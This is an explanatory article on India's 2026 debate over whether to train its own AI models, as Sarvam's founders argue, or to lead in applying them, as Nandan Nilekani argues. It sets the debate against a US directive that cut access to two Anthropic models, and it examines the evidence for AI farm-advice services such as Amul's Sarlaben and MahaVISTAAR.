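# Should India build its own AI models or lead in using them? The debate around Sarvam's 2026 funding round

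## What are the two views, and why were they set against each other in June 2026?

Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, Indian business leaders have disagreed about India's role in artificial intelligence. Nandan Nilekani, co-founder and chairman of the IT services company Infosys, wants India to become the "use-case capital of the world". On this use-case view, Indians should focus on applying AI to practical tasks at very large scale and leave the most expensive model-building to companies abroad. Vivek Raghavan, co-founder of the Bengaluru start-up Sarvam AI, holds the domestic-model view that India must train and run large models of its own.

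The argument was already some years old in June 2026, when the US government cut foreigners off from two of the most advanced American models. Within days, Sarvam announced a $300 million funding round. The Indian business press linked the two events and presented the two men as being on opposite sides.

### The AI stack, from the phone call down

Much of the dispute is about which parts of the AI supply chain (engineers call it the "AI stack") a country needs to control. A user of that stack might be a cotton farmer in Telangana who calls an advice line and asks in Telugu why her plants' leaves are curling. A few seconds later, a synthetic voice would answer in Telugu.

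The advice line is an application, the top layer of the stack. The layer below it is a platform, software that joins several models into one service. According to NVIDIA, the American chip company, the systems Sarvam builds for such calls use speech recognition to turn the sound into text, then a large language model (LLM) to compose a reply, and then text-to-speech software to read it aloud.

The language model in the middle is a foundation model, meaning a large model trained on broad data. People can build many different applications on it, so the model that drafts an answer about cotton could also draft an insurance letter. The world's most capable foundation models at any given time are called frontier models, and answering a question about curling leaves may well not require one.

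Making a model and using it are separate jobs. To train a model, developers feed it huge quantities of text, split into tokens (roughly words or parts of words), and adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, until it predicts text well. Inference means running the finished model, which happens with every call to the advice line. The line's operator could buy inference over the internet from a foreign company and pay by the token, but that company could later stop selling it. Or the operator could download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the trained parameters, and run it on its own machines. Sarvam published its two largest models, Sarvam-30B and Sarvam-105B, this way in February 2026, according to AJuniorVC's profile of the company, *Can $1.5B Sarvam be India’s Intelligence Infrastructure?* The numbers in the models' names are their sizes in billions of parameters.

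The layers below the models are data centres and cloud services, then chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), and then energy. In Business Today's *The Sarvam Moment*, a magazine feature from March 2026, Raghavan called energy the most fundamental layer. He said of chips, "We are not in that race today", and thought that might change in perhaps five years. Another gap was running imported chips efficiently at scale. Sarvam worked in the model layer, he said, but somebody still had to turn models into platforms and platforms into applications for particular industries.

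Sovereign AI is AI that a country can build, run and keep running without another country's permission. The term means little unless the speaker specifies which layers of the technology it covers. Sarvam's engineers trained their models from scratch in India, but on 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips, which Yotta Data Services provided under the IndiaAI Mission, the government's programme of subsidised compute and grants. An advice line that ran on a Sarvam model in an Indian data centre would therefore be sovereign in its application, platform and model, but dependent on the United States for its chips. Business Today's *India’s AI dream runs on a stack it does not control* (2026) also lists software frameworks among the foreign dependencies.

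Digital public infrastructure (DPI) means shared digital systems open to all, such as India's Aadhaar identity system and UPI payments system. Neither is part of the AI stack, but the advice line might use Aadhaar to confirm the farmer's identity before discussing her subsidy claim, and UPI to take a payment. DPI matters here mainly because both men helped to build it.

### Two Aadhaar veterans

Nilekani was the founding chairman of the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), the agency that issues Aadhaar numbers. Raghavan was its chief product manager and biometric architect. Before volunteering for the agency, he had trained as an engineer, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and become a vice president at a chip-design software company. According to a speaker's biography in Ashoka University's *Building Generative AI for (in) India* (2024), he joined just as the agency issued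 its first number and was still there when it issued its billionth.

Nilekani and Raghavan have drawn different lessons from Aadhaar. *India Will Become A Leader In Applied AI* (Mukherjee, 2026) quotes Nilekani as expecting India to apply AI "at population scale", as it had done with digital public infrastructure (DPI). He sees Aadhaar mainly as a feat of delivery. Raghavan emphasizes the technology underneath it. When Aadhaar began, he said in Business Today's *There's no reason we can't do these things in India* (2026), foreign companies owned the standards for identity, and the Aadhaar team built an indigenous system on open standards.

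Nilekani, the best-known advocate of leaving large models to others, also supported the research group that one founder of Sarvam, India's most prominent model company, came from. Pratyush Kumar, who had worked at IBM and Microsoft Research, co-founded the group, AI4Bharat, which builds open datasets and models for Indian languages at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. BloombergQuint's *UPI Moment For Compute, An Indian Fintech LLM, Sarvam's First Demo* describes the group as backed by Nilekani, and Raghavan was chief mentor of the Nilekani Center there. Raghavan and Kumar founded Sarvam in August 2023, according to its website, with Kumar as chief executive. They wanted to build India's own LLM, according to Outlook Business' *Changemakers 2024*.

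Nilekani was also a guest at the launch of Sarvam's first commercial products in August 2024, as TelecomLive's *Sarvam launches GenAI platform for India* reported. He praised Sarvam for making AI accessible and affordable and called for "frugal innovation in AI", according to Elets News Network's *Sarvam AI Launches Enterprise-Focused GenAI Services* (2024). Little in the launch gave him reason to object. Sarvam offered voice agents in ten Indian languages from one rupee a minute and a model of only two billion parameters, according to its launch statement, *Sarvam Launches Revolutionary Full-Stack Generative AI Platform for India* (2024). The statement also set out a programme of voice interfaces, small and efficient models, software agents that carry out tasks, and data kept inside the country.

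Both men have money or position at stake. Infosys makes money by fitting other companies' technology into its clients' businesses, so it benefits from having plenty of foreign models to choose from. In the months before June 2026 it had announced partnerships with both Anthropic and OpenAI, as Business Today (2026) reported. In October 2026 Nilekani told a Bloomberg forum that more work was coming to companies like Infosys, according to IANS's *India will lead in how AI is diffused, delivered* (2026). Infosys's interests are not entirely on one side, though, since NVIDIA also names it as a customer for Sarvam's voice agents. Raghavan's interest is more direct, because he sells Indian models and wants the Indian state to buy them. In February 2026 he urged governments to act as "a buyer of first resort", and told Business Today (2026) that this would make "companies like us able to pay the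 bills". Each man recommends a policy that would suit his own company, so their factual claims need checking against independent evidence.

### The week of 12 June

On 12 June, an export-control directive from the US government required the American company Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national. To comply, Anthropic switched both models off for all customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Its other models stayed available. The timing was awkward for Indian IT because the industry's largest company, Tata Consultancy Services, had announced a day earlier that it would train 50,000 employees on Anthropic's Claude.

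By then it was early Saturday morning in India. About thirteen hours later, Business Today published *Why Nandan Nilekani is facing social media heat after US Anthropic curbs* (2026). Critics had gone back to a speech Nilekani gave in 2024 at a Bengaluru summit run by Meta, Facebook's owner, in which he advised India against building "one more LLM". Business Today's *'Blaming Infosys, Murthy, Nandan is misplaced'* (2026) reported that the entrepreneur Chinmay Singh defended him on Sunday. Singh argued that Infosys's founders had no duty to risk their own fortunes on a model, and that India's bureaucracy had driven away the people who might have built one. Kumar commented the same day. In Business Today's *'Don't confuse access with ownership'* (2026), he called the ban "a good instigation" for more people to see the need for sovereignty.

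Then came three Business Today articles on three successive days. Only in the earliest did the magazine name both men.

On Monday 15 June, Business Today published an essay on technological sovereignty. It introduced Nilekani as one of the most vocal advocates of applications over models, and countered him with Raghavan's warning that India risked a new form of "technological colonisation". The writer took the warning and Raghavan's description of the stack from the March feature, so Raghavan had spoken about three months before the US order he now seemed to be addressing. The essay also attributes to Raghavan the statement that real sovereignty requires control of the entire stack. In March the magazine had made that statement itself, though Raghavan's quoted remarks support its substance. The essay correctly attributes the restriction to the US government at the start, but later attributes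 it to a "US court". No court was involved in the directive that Anthropic described. The writer openly took Raghavan's side and did not mention Sarvam's fundraising.

Coverage first included the funding on Tuesday 16 June, after Sarvam had announced its round with HCLTech, another large Indian IT services company, as lead investor. Agarwal (2026) published a new interview, *Sarvam's Vivek Raghavan on why sovereign AI is no longer optional*, in which Raghavan responded to the week's events. The interview does not mention Nilekani. Raghavan told her that India "can't rely on anybody else". He conceded that the United States and China were far ahead, and concluded that India probably had to spend more than it already was to catch up. He asked for compute, models and inference infrastructure inside India, and for patient capital for a handful of "national champions".

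On 17 June Business Today extended the question to other start-ups that the IndiaAI Mission supports. Ganesh Gopalan of the voice-AI company Gnani.ai called sovereignty "non-negotiable" and thought talent was India's best opportunity. The article quoted Raghavan again: "Even if we are lagging behind, we have to do it." Suraj Amonkar, chief AI research officer at the listed company Fractal, wanted India both to pursue frontier research and to become a "use-case capital". That phrase, uncredited here, was Nilekani's, and he had used it to argue that India should choose between the two.

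Neither Nilekani nor Raghavan appears to have answered the other directly, in that week or since. Journalists drew the contrast between them, and Outlook Business also set Nilekani against the advocates of sovereign frontier models. The personal quarrel that week was between the author Rajiv Malhotra and the former Infosys finance chief Mohandas Pai, who traded insults on X over what ThePrint's *AI bubble vs digital colonisation* called the "Anthropic feud". Nilekani and Raghavan have each continued to make their own case. In August, Nilekani repeated that India could become the world's use-case capital, according to IANS's *India poised to lead next phase of AI revolution* (2026). In November, Raghavan compared India's position to the colonial cotton trade, with data now going out and intelligence coming back in, according to Business Today's *India's ChatGPT obsession is no measure of AI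 success* (2026).

### Where they actually disagree

The two views are closer than the headlines made them seem. Sarvam's founders want widespread use of AI as much as Nilekani does. Kumar said in March that the national goal should be to "get it in the hands of as many people as possible", and in September he predicted that India would lead the world in adoption, according to Business Standard's *India will lead in AI adoption, scale over next decade* (2026).

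Nilekani has not opposed every Indian model. His critics in June focused on his line about "one more LLM", but in the fuller quotation, which Business Today printed the next day, he went on to say that Indians should use the big American models to create synthetic data (text that one model generates for training another) and "build small language models quickly". Sarvam's two-billion-parameter model of 2024 was small enough to fit that plan.

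Sarvam-105B is about fifty times as large, and it is a general-purpose model, the kind Nilekani would leave to "the big boys" of Silicon Valley. Raghavan told Agarwal that part of the new money would go into training even larger models. Few people can do this work, and Sarvam put the core group building its LLMs at about 15. Under Nilekani's plan, engineers like these would build the farmer's advice line, with its Telugu speech software and perhaps a small model for crops, and use a foreign general-purpose model if they needed one. Raghavan wants some of them to train the general-purpose model as well, even though it will lag behind the American and Chinese ones for years. The two men disagree about whether scarce Indian money and talent should go into that training.

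## Why does Nandan Nilekani say India should aim to be the world's AI use-case capital?

Nilekani has given his reasons for the use-case view piecemeal since 2023, in speeches, interviews and one essay, and does not seem to have set them out as a formal argument. Put together, they amount to four claims:

1. Training frontier models is a poor use of India's money.
2. Models are becoming commodities, meaning interchangeable goods that many suppliers sell, so most of the value will go to whoever applies them.
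3. Indians have learned from Aadhaar and UPI how to bring technology to a billion people.
4. What most of those people lack is AI they can talk to in their own language, at a price that makes sense in rupees.

If all four claims hold, the use-case view follows. The argument depends most on the claim about commodities. If a few companies kept control of models nobody else could match, they could charge Indian users whatever they liked or refuse to serve them. India might then have to train its own models, even at a bad price.

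### How the argument grew

In December 2023, the IMF published *Unlocking India's Potential with AI* (2023), an essay by Nilekani and Tanuj Bhojwani, head of a non-profit programme called People+AI. They predicted that before 2030 more Indians would use AI every day than people in any other country. They calculated from census data that two Indians picked at random have only a 36% chance of sharing a language. Roughly one in four Indians cannot read or write. Someone who cannot fill in a welfare form has to rely on an agent, who may be misinformed or corrupt. A voice assistant could do the agent's job, and India already had Aadhaar, UPI and 790 million mobile broadband users to help deliver it. They wrote that "the hard part has always been in the distribution, not the solution," but did not argue against training models.

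Nilekani argued that India should aim to be the world's AI use-case capital at a People+AI event in Bengaluru in May 2024. "We are not in the arms race to build the next LLM," he said, according to Northeast Herald's *India aims to be the AI use-case capital of the world*. He wanted Indians to use the technology already available rather than wait for a "$10-trillion model". His "big boys" speech followed in October. In December he told reporters that "Foundation models are not the best use of your money," as quoted in Business Today's *'If India has $50 billion to spend...'* (2024). If India had $50 billion, he said, it should spend it on compute, infrastructure and an AI cloud.

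The claim that AI models are a commodity seems to have become prominent only in 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled Western ones at far lower cost. In April that year, Nilekani told a Carnegie India conference that DeepSeek had "accelerated the commoditization of models", according to The Hindu's *AI turning out harder to implement at scale than thought*. He said nobody should worry about the absence of an Indian model, because when a better one arrives, "we just replace the old one with the new one". He was much more concerned about adoption, which he expected to take 10 to 15 years worldwide. In Entrepreneur India's *The hype levels are unprecedented… we need a reality check on AI* (2025), he said India could go faster because people there already used their phones for payments and other transactions.

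In February 2026 Nilekani shared a stage in New Delhi with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Although his company sells frontier models, Amodei agreed that adoption was the bottleneck. He said the technology could have a much greater economic effect than it was having, even if it stopped improving that day, because businesses take time to change. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Fireside Conversation* (2026), Nilekani called diffusion "both an art and a science". He described much of the work as winning trust, making policy and bargaining with incumbents.

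He also described a new international coalition, whose members include Anthropic, Google, the Gates Foundation and the UN Development Programme. Its target is "100 diffusion pathways by 2030". A pathway is a playbook made by people who have already deployed AI for some purpose, so that others can repeat it. It covers the software, the safety rules and the ways to get institutions to share their data. Nilekani's example was a farm-advice system that took nine months to build in the state of Maharashtra. Using what they had learned, teams built one in Ethiopia in three months, and then a livestock version for the Indian dairy cooperative Amul in three weeks. The shorter build times suggest that teams can reuse each other's work, but a system built quickly may still do little for farmers' incomes.

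### What he does want India to build

Nilekani's position allows for India to build more than apps, though it is sometimes read as apps only. He said he would spend a hypothetical $50 billion, about forty times the IndiaAI Mission's budget, on the "raw materials and engines of this game", by which he meant the layers below the applications.

Buying computers before models makes some sense. An Indian data centre can switch to the best model each year, whereas a model trained in 2026 may look dated by 2028. But chips age too, and India imports them. Owning a data centre also doesn't give the operator the right to run a closed American model in it. An Indian operator who wanted control without paying for training would need open-weight models, so Nilekani's plan depends on other people continuing to publish good ones.

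People+AI launched a project along these lines, called Open Cloud Compute, at the May 2024 event. It aimed to connect many small data centres through common technical rules, so that customers could find and use capacity across the whole network. The event also included the "arms race" speech and, according to Northeast Herald, the launch of a language model for banks and insurers that the fintech company Setu had developed with Sarvam.

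He also wants India to own language data. At the Raisina Dialogue, a foreign-policy conference in New Delhi, in March 2026, he described an open collection of voice samples in India's 22 official languages. Anyone may train on it, and he named Meta and Sarvam as users. In the session transcript, *AI, India & the Speed of Light* (2026), he also describes how developers built AI tools in three weeks for Bhili, the language of a tribal community in western India. A Bhil farmer could then ask a chatbot questions in Bhili.

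He also continued to back small Indian models after his 2024 speech. In April 2025 he spoke approvingly of those in the national AI mission and said they needed to be scaled up, according to IANS's *India scaling up its AI mission, says Nandan Nilekani*.

His remarks about infrastructure are harder to reconcile. In August 2026 he criticised the West for concentrating on "larger models, more chips, more data centres", as IANS reported, and said that infrastructure "eventually gets commoditised". Mukherjee, covering the same speech, summarised his advice as applying AI in schools, farming and health care instead of competing in infrastructure. But he had wanted the $50 billion for chips and data centres. He may have changed his mind. More probably he distinguishes between having enough computing capacity, an amount he has not specified, and racing to have the most, since in February 2026 he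 was still telling governments they needed "massive compute".

### Are models becoming commodities?

Nilekani made the commodity claim most fully at the Raisina session, to an audience of largely diplomats and policy planners. He expects AI to remain competitive, a view he warned them might sound contrarian. Investors assume that a few companies will dominate AI, he said, because two make nearly all mobile operating systems and three dominate cloud computing in the West. But investors have put so much money into AI that five American companies, perhaps six, now build frontier models, as do at least five Chinese ones. Know-how spreads quickly, and the lead changes hands every few months, like "hopscotch". In his view, artificial general intelligence, the hoped-for AI that could match people at almost any mental task, is partly a fundraising story, because investors will hand over $100 billion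 only if they believe that whoever gets there first will own the market.

A buyer in such a market can replace one supplier with another, or "one country with another country". Nilekani compared AI to electricity, whose users don't ask who generated it. But governments care a good deal about which foreign countries their power and fuel come from, so the comparison is less reassuring than he intended.

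The claim has two parts, that models are interchangeable and that the profits will go to those who apply them. The first part has better evidence, at least for everyday work. Prices for a given level of ability have fallen steeply since ChatGPT appeared, and the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, trail the best closed American ones by months rather than years. The supply of open-weight models may also grow. In August 2026, *What Silicon Valley's Open-Weight AI Push Means for India* (Sridharan, 2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had joined Jensen Huang of Nvidia in arguing for them, though Sridharan still wanted India to keep its own models.

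A delay of some months matters little to the cotton farmer's advice line, but it is a serious problem for a bank trying to find the holes in its software before an attacker with a newer model does. TechRepublic's *India's Sovereign AI Push Runs Into US Model Access Limits* similarly reports that open-weight models can replace American systems in many commercial and government uses, especially where local languages matter, but that India has fewer proven alternatives of its own for frontier cybersecurity, advanced coding and scientific work.

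At Raisina, Nilekani used Sarvam as an example of how know-how spreads. He said the company had just launched what somebody else had built a year earlier, when models of that size were the cutting edge. His dates were imprecise, since OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, was already larger than Sarvam's biggest model, and size is a poor guide to quality. The example does support his broader point that a small company outside America and China can now train a large model, but it also makes the case for discouraging such companies harder to understand.

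Swapping one model for another also takes more work than Nilekani suggested in 2025, when he called it "no big deal". In the same speech, he said that an error rate of even one or two percent could damage a company's brand. A company that took errors that seriously would have to retest its whole service each time it changed the underlying model.

AI prices have fallen, but not yet to the level Nilekani wants. In April 2025 he said each request should cost as little as ₹1, which The Hindu noted was possible only with small models. Ten months later he still thought that the cost of inference had "to drop dramatically" for poorer countries, and that a service spending ₹500 on a customer's query could not work, according to Babushahi's *Cheaper AI inference and open architectures essential for mass adoption* (2026). Competition pushes a commodity's price towards its production cost, but that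 may still be more than an Indian farmer can pay. Low prices also don't always come from competition. Raghavan told Business Today that foreign companies which spend billions on AI and then give it away are "dumping", selling below cost to capture a market. If he is right, some of today's prices will rise once the subsidies stop.

The evidence that profits are moving away from AI models is weaker. If they already were, the companies that sell models should be struggling to charge for them, but Anthropic's annualised revenue in India doubled between October 2025 and June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (2026). Nilekani told Infosys's shareholders in June 2026 that AI services could be a $300–400 billion market by 2030, but this is a forecast, and Infosys hopes to sell those services.

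Krutrim, an AI company founded by the ride-hailing entrepreneur Bhavish Aggarwal, moved from building foundation models to selling cloud and AI infrastructure services, and reported revenue of ₹3 billion for the 2026 financial year. Its move away from models fits Nilekani's warning that they are a bad business for Indians to be in. But Krutrim moved down the stack, into infrastructure, while Nilekani's theory is that the money is at the top.

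### The June order

At Raisina, three months before the June order, the moderator asked Nilekani how India could rely on AI when two powers controlled so much of the supply. "Even if somebody shuts off a company, then somebody else will do it," he replied. He added that attempts to restrict the technology, including American limits on chip sales to China, would only delay its spread.

The order was a fair test of Nilekani's answer, which partly held up, because Indians could still use Anthropic's other models and those of its competitors. But when he told the same audience that ten suppliers mean competition where two would mean a duopoly, he was counting companies. The US government can give orders to all the American companies, as it showed in June, and the Chinese government can do the same to all the Chinese ones, so an Indian buyer worried about government orders has closer to two suppliers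 than ten.

Open-weight models are a partial answer, because nobody can take back a copy already running in an Indian data centre. Sridhar Vembu, founder of the Indian software company Zoho, drew this conclusion within days, urging Indians to turn to smaller and open models, including Chinese ones, The Next Web reported. Vembu was arguing for independence from America, but his advice follows fairly well from Nilekani's premises.

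Nilekani does not appear to have changed his argument. At the Bloomberg forum in October he said that "you cannot bottle this technology", almost the same words he had used in March, and that many more chips were coming. The IANS report of that speech does not mention the order, and neither do the reports of his August speech. After June, his critics could point to a government that had managed to restrict two models for a while.

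### Gupta, Srinivas and the case for doing both

At the Bengaluru Tech Summit in November 2024, Manish Gupta, director of Google Research India, said of Nilekani, "He is not preaching what he practised." Gupta argued that Nilekani had started with foundations rather than use cases when he built Aadhaar, and that India should do the same with AI. According to Business Today, Nilekani responded with the $50 billion remark, which addressed the cost of models but not the point about Aadhaar.

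Nilekani could have answered that Aadhaar began with two practical problems. By his account at Raisina, many Indians had no birth certificate or other papers, and the government was losing welfare money to fraud. In that sense he did start from a use. But his team built a general-purpose system. He said it only confirmed that "John is John", and other people later found uses for that in opening bank accounts and getting mobile connections. Gupta is right that the foundation came before most of the applications. The equivalent foundation for AI could be a large language model, but it could also be compute or language data, both of which Nilekani wants to build.

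In January 2025 Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the American AI search company Perplexity, called Nilekani "awesome" but said he was wrong to push Indians to ignore model-training skills and only build on top of other people's models. Srinivas said it was "essential to do both", and that he had made the same mistake at Perplexity, where he had assumed that training would cost too much. According to NDTV's *Indian-Origin CEO Criticises "Awesome" Nandan Nilekani's "Wrong" Stance On AI* (2025), he cited India's space agency as proof that Indians could do great things cheaply.

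DeepSeek's success supports both Srinivas and Nilekani. If training a good model is cheap, India can afford to do it, which weakens Nilekani's objection to the expense. But many others can afford it too, and an Indian model has to compete with all of theirs. Srinivas's argument about skills is stronger. Engineers who train models learn things they can't learn by paying to use someone else's, and Nilekani's plan needs that knowledge, because even small models are hard to build well without people who understand training. Nilekani did not tell Indians to ignore model training altogether, although Srinivas's post implied that he did. Still, a country that trains only small models may lose its best researchers to places that train large ones.

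Naveen Ashish and Jaijit Bhattacharya also challenged Nilekani by name, in Outlook Business' *Why India Must Build Its Own Language Models*. They listed techniques that make capable models cheap: pruning the parts of a model that contribute little, adapting a model to a new task by adjusting only a small set of parameters, and distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a large "teacher". This partly fails as a reply to Nilekani, because all three techniques start from a model that somebody has already trained, usually at great expense. He had recommended much the same approach in October 2024.

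Their argument about language is stronger. They say imported models will always fall short in a country with 22 official languages and many more dialects. "Always" is too strong, but Amodei admitted in February 2026 that Anthropic's models were still weaker in India's less common languages than in English. The company was collecting more data, and its newest model had improved in ten of those languages. Nilekani sees this as a reason to publish Indian-language data so that every developer's models improve. A foreign company may still decide that a language with few paying customers isn't worth the effort, and then someone in India has to do the training.

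Debjani Ghosh, a former head of India's software industry association, called frontier research versus diffusion "the wrong debate" on a Carnegie Endowment podcast. Unless India can turn its own data into intelligence, she argued, it will be spreading imported intelligence that it may not always have access to. Her objection is about who controls the supply, so it applies even if Nilekani is right about costs and prices. His only answer to it has been that nobody can control the supply.

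### Whose side is UPI on?

Nilekani offers UPI as proof that India can spread technology to everyone. The system handled about 10 billion payments a month when he wrote his 2023 essay and about 21 billion by March 2026, for some 500 million people. His critics can also cite UPI, because Indians built it. Nilekani himself said at Raisina that the country's digital systems were "built here" and that their "complete sovereignty is right here". He added that nobody had planned it that way, but it had turned out to be strategic. Raghavan, who worked on the same systems, concluded that long-term sovereignty matters far more than a short-term advantage in chips or model size, according to Business Today's *India's AI Sovereignty Push* (2026).

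But UPI, which Indians built, is only one layer of the payment system. It is a shared set of rules and connections that lets a customer of any bank pay a customer of any other. Its designers left the apps to anyone who wanted to make them. The moderator at Raisina pointed out that some of the most successful companies in Indian payments are foreign, and most people reach UPI through a phone that runs an American operating system.

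Each new user also makes a payment network more useful to everyone already on it, while a language model gains much less from having more users. A payment network's rules do not go out of date in a year, but a better language model may replace an existing one within months. If Nilekani is right that AI has no winner-take-all market, AI models lack the quality that made UPI worth owning. The open voice data and open networks he promotes are more like UPI. With them, for instance, a villager with solar panels could tell a software agent in her own language to sell her spare electricity. UPI therefore supports the critics' claim that Indians can build and control a foundation, but it does little to show that the foundation should be a large model.

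Aadhaar's success supports Nilekani's case less than he supposes. At the peak, 1.5 million people enrolled in a day. They were "hungry for an ID", he recalled at Raisina, because they could not get a job or satisfy a policeman without one, and few people need a chatbot that badly. Aadhaar's task was also easier, since it only had to check whether a fingerprint matched. A chatbot's answer about curling cotton leaves can sound right and be wrong, and Nilekani has said that people forgive machines' mistakes much less readily than each other's. He has also called government the hardest place to make AI work, because departments guard their data, and government runs many of the services he most wants AI to improve.

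## What has using AI widely achieved in India so far?

Nilekani expects AI to improve people's lives once enough of them use it. To check that, it helps to distinguish between reach, use and benefit. Reach is the number of people who could use a service or who receive something from it. Use is how many of them actually use it, and how often. Benefit is how much better off they are than they would have been without it.

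Indian officials and companies have published large numbers for the reach of AI services, smaller ones for their use, and very little on their benefit. Suppose 10,000 cotton farmers in Telangana call an advice line that is open to a million. The line has a reach of a million and 10,000 users. If the callers harvest more cotton than they did the year before, the advice may have helped, but the rain may have too. Measuring the benefit would require comparing farmers who had the line with similar farmers who did not, ideally with villages chosen at random to get it first.

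### Amul's dairy assistant

Sarlaben is an AI assistant for the dairy farmers of Amul, a cooperative in Gujarat. A farmer can call it from any phone and ask in Gujarati about feed, vaccinations, a sick cow or a subsidy. Smartphone owners can also reach it through Amul's app. According to *How Amul is building a voice AI assistant for 3.6 million farmers*, a page by Plivo, the company that carries the calls, the answers draw on treatment records for 30 million cattle and on Amul's milk purchases, which number more than two billion a year.

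Nilekani says the project began at a meeting with Prime Minister Narendra Modi on 8 January 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *India Can Lead World In AI Diffusion For Public Good*. When they discussed AI for farmers, Modi suggested covering cattle too, because animals cannot tell anyone they are ill. His office brought in officials and Amul the same day, and Gujarat's chief minister launched Sarlaben on 11 February, nearly five weeks later. Nilekani's figure of three weeks may therefore cover only the time spent building it.

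Shankar Maruwada (2026), in *Earn the trust of farmers for AI diffusion across farms*, gives the same figure and the same explanation, that Amul's team could reuse work from Maharashtra. Maruwada and Nilekani are co-founders of the EkStep Foundation, which AI News says backed Sarlaben together with India's IT ministry, so both were praising their own foundation's project.

The figure usually cited for Sarlaben is 3.6 million. DeshGujarat's *Amul launches AI assistant ‘Sarlaben’ to support Gujarat dairy farmers* (2026) gives this as the number of milk producers, most of them women, whom Amul hopes to serve in more than 18,500 villages. That is the cooperative's membership, so it measures potential reach. AI News also mentions a million downloads, but those are of Amul's general app for farmers, and many people who installed it may never have used Sarlaben. Plivo would benefit from publicizing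 heavy use, but its advertising page gives no count of calls.

Nilekani said the project showed that AI could bring "direct, measurable benefits at scale", but the report of his speech contains no measurement of those benefits. None of these accounts describes a controlled evaluation. Amul could run one more easily than most organisations, because it already records how much milk each farmer sells. Plivo reports that the cooperative has begun phoning farmers to introduce them to Sarlaben. If Amul chose at random which villages to phone first, it could compare milk sales and cattle deaths there with those in villages it had not yet phoned.

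### Maharashtra's farm adviser

The Maharashtra government launched MahaVISTAAR, the service whose design Amul reused, in May 2025. The service gives farmers weather forecasts, market prices, crop advice and information about government schemes, by voice or text. The language model only works out what the farmer is asking, fetches the answer from official sources such as agricultural universities and the weather service, and puts it into simple words.

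In *OpenAgriNet*, a set of slides from EkStep, Jagadish Babu gives the example of a farmer who asks whether her wheat is at risk of disease this week. The system looks up the humidity and temperature in her district, the crop's growth stage from satellite data, and the conditions in which each pest spreads. It then warns her of yellow rust and tells her when to inspect the field. The slides call this "minimal reasoning". The system needs the weather service's current data because a model's own knowledge dates from its training.

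This design suits the use-case view well, because a model that mostly fetches and rephrases is fairly easy to replace. OpenAgriNet, the open-source project behind MahaVISTAAR, has published code for a voice version, *Voice OAN API*, which lets an operator choose between OpenAI's models, the same models through Microsoft's cloud, and an open-weight model on the operator's own machines. These options don't show which model answers farmers in Maharashtra or Gujarat. Anthropic says it is "working towards" deployments of Claude through the same project.

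Reports differ on how many people have MahaVISTAAR. The IndiaAI Mission reported 2.2 million downloads in a casebook for the AI summit of February 2026. Four months later, Pawar (2026), in *AI Farmer*, reported that the app had just passed one million. Maharashtra's chief minister has spoken of three million users, according to NewKerala's *Maharashtra Leads India's AI Revolution in Agriculture with New Policy*. Total downloads cannot fall, so either the figures measure different things or at least one is wrong. The casebook's more useful numbers are 400,000 active farmers and 1.5 million questions, or just under four questions each.

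Manoj Mahajan, one of the farmers Pawar interviewed, liked the weather updates and said people with little schooling could use the voice chat. He wanted to send in his soil tests over WhatsApp. Mahajan also runs a farmers' company, so he may not be typical.

The casebook's editors wrote that they had rejected entries without measurable outcomes, but the MahaVISTAAR entry has none. Its author, who directs the state project responsible for the service, writes that farmers have become more confident in their decisions but does not say how anyone established this. Some of the outcomes reported in other entries are hard to believe. A company called Map My Crop reports that sugarcane yields rose by more than 57%, but by its own tonnages they more than doubled. Another company, Alt Carbon, compares its rice growers with the national average, which shows little about what the same fields would have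 produced without its help. According to a disclaimer at the front, the people who submitted the figures are responsible for all of them.

### What the central government runs

The central government's oldest large farm chatbot, Kisan e-Mitra, mainly answers questions about PM-KISAN, a scheme that pays income support to farmers. By March 2026 it had handled more than 9.5 million queries from 5.3 million farmers, an average of fewer than two each, according to a reply in parliament reported by TelecomTalk. A farmer who wants to know whether her payment has arrived may need to ask only once, so the low average isn't necessarily a bad sign for this chatbot.

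The official rate of use looks doubtful, however. Lokmat Times quoted the government as saying the chatbot had answered 9.3 million queries by December 2025 and was handling over 8,000 a day. At that pace it would have answered more than 600,000 more by late March, but the reported total rose by only about 200,000. Either traffic had dropped or the March figure was already out of date.

In February 2026 the government added Bharat-VISTAAR, a national version of the Maharashtra service that farmers can also reach by dialling 155261. NITI Aayog, the government's policy institute, titled its page on the platform *How Bharat-VISTAAR Is Connecting 140M+ Farmers to Smarter Agriculture*. By August the platform had served just over 300,000 farmers, about 0.2% of 140 million, according to IndiAgri's *AI reaches over 5.28 crore farmers, but Centre yet to assess impact* (2026). They had sent 7.2 million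 queries, or about 24 each, which suggests heavy repeat use unless the count of farmers leaves out people who phoned without registering.

At least one government service runs on an American model. Staff at government farm call centres use Krishi Saathi, which the non-profit Wadhwani AI built on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. It turns data from the weather service into short summaries in 11 Indian languages, and has handled more than 279,000 queries. A human adviser reads the model's answer before the farmer hears it, and may catch obvious mistakes.

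In the same August reply to parliament, the junior agriculture minister, Ramnath Thakur, said the government had not specifically assessed what AI had done for farming. By then it had spent ₹3.6 billion of the year's ₹5 billion budget for digital agriculture, which also covers projects without AI.

Such assessments are feasible in India. A workshop report from NCAER (2026), an economics institute in Delhi, describes several field experiments. In one, Uttara Madurai Ananthkrishnan tested an app that sent safety alerts to truck drivers. Drivers soon ignored messages like "stay safe", so her team wrote 500 alerts with Bollywood themes. Compliance with safety rules was 18.2% higher among drivers who got these than among drivers who got none. A researcher could test crop advice in much the same way.

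### Monsoon forecasts by text message

The best evidence that AI has changed what Indian farmers do comes from monsoon forecasts sent by text message, without a chatbot. Before the summer sowing season of 2025, the government texted 38.8 million farmers in 13 states a forecast of when the monsoon would reach their area. Farmers who sow after an early shower can lose their seedlings if the monsoon is still weeks away.

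Researchers made the forecasts by combining Google's NeuralGCM weather model, an AI model from the European weather centre, and 125 years of Indian rainfall records, Lokmat Times reported. When the government surveyed recipients afterwards, between 31% and 52% said they had changed when they sowed or how they prepared their land. The reports mention no comparison group. Some of these farmers would have changed their plans anyway, and changing plans does not necessarily increase harvests. Still, asking farmers about specific decisions provides more useful evidence than counting downloads.

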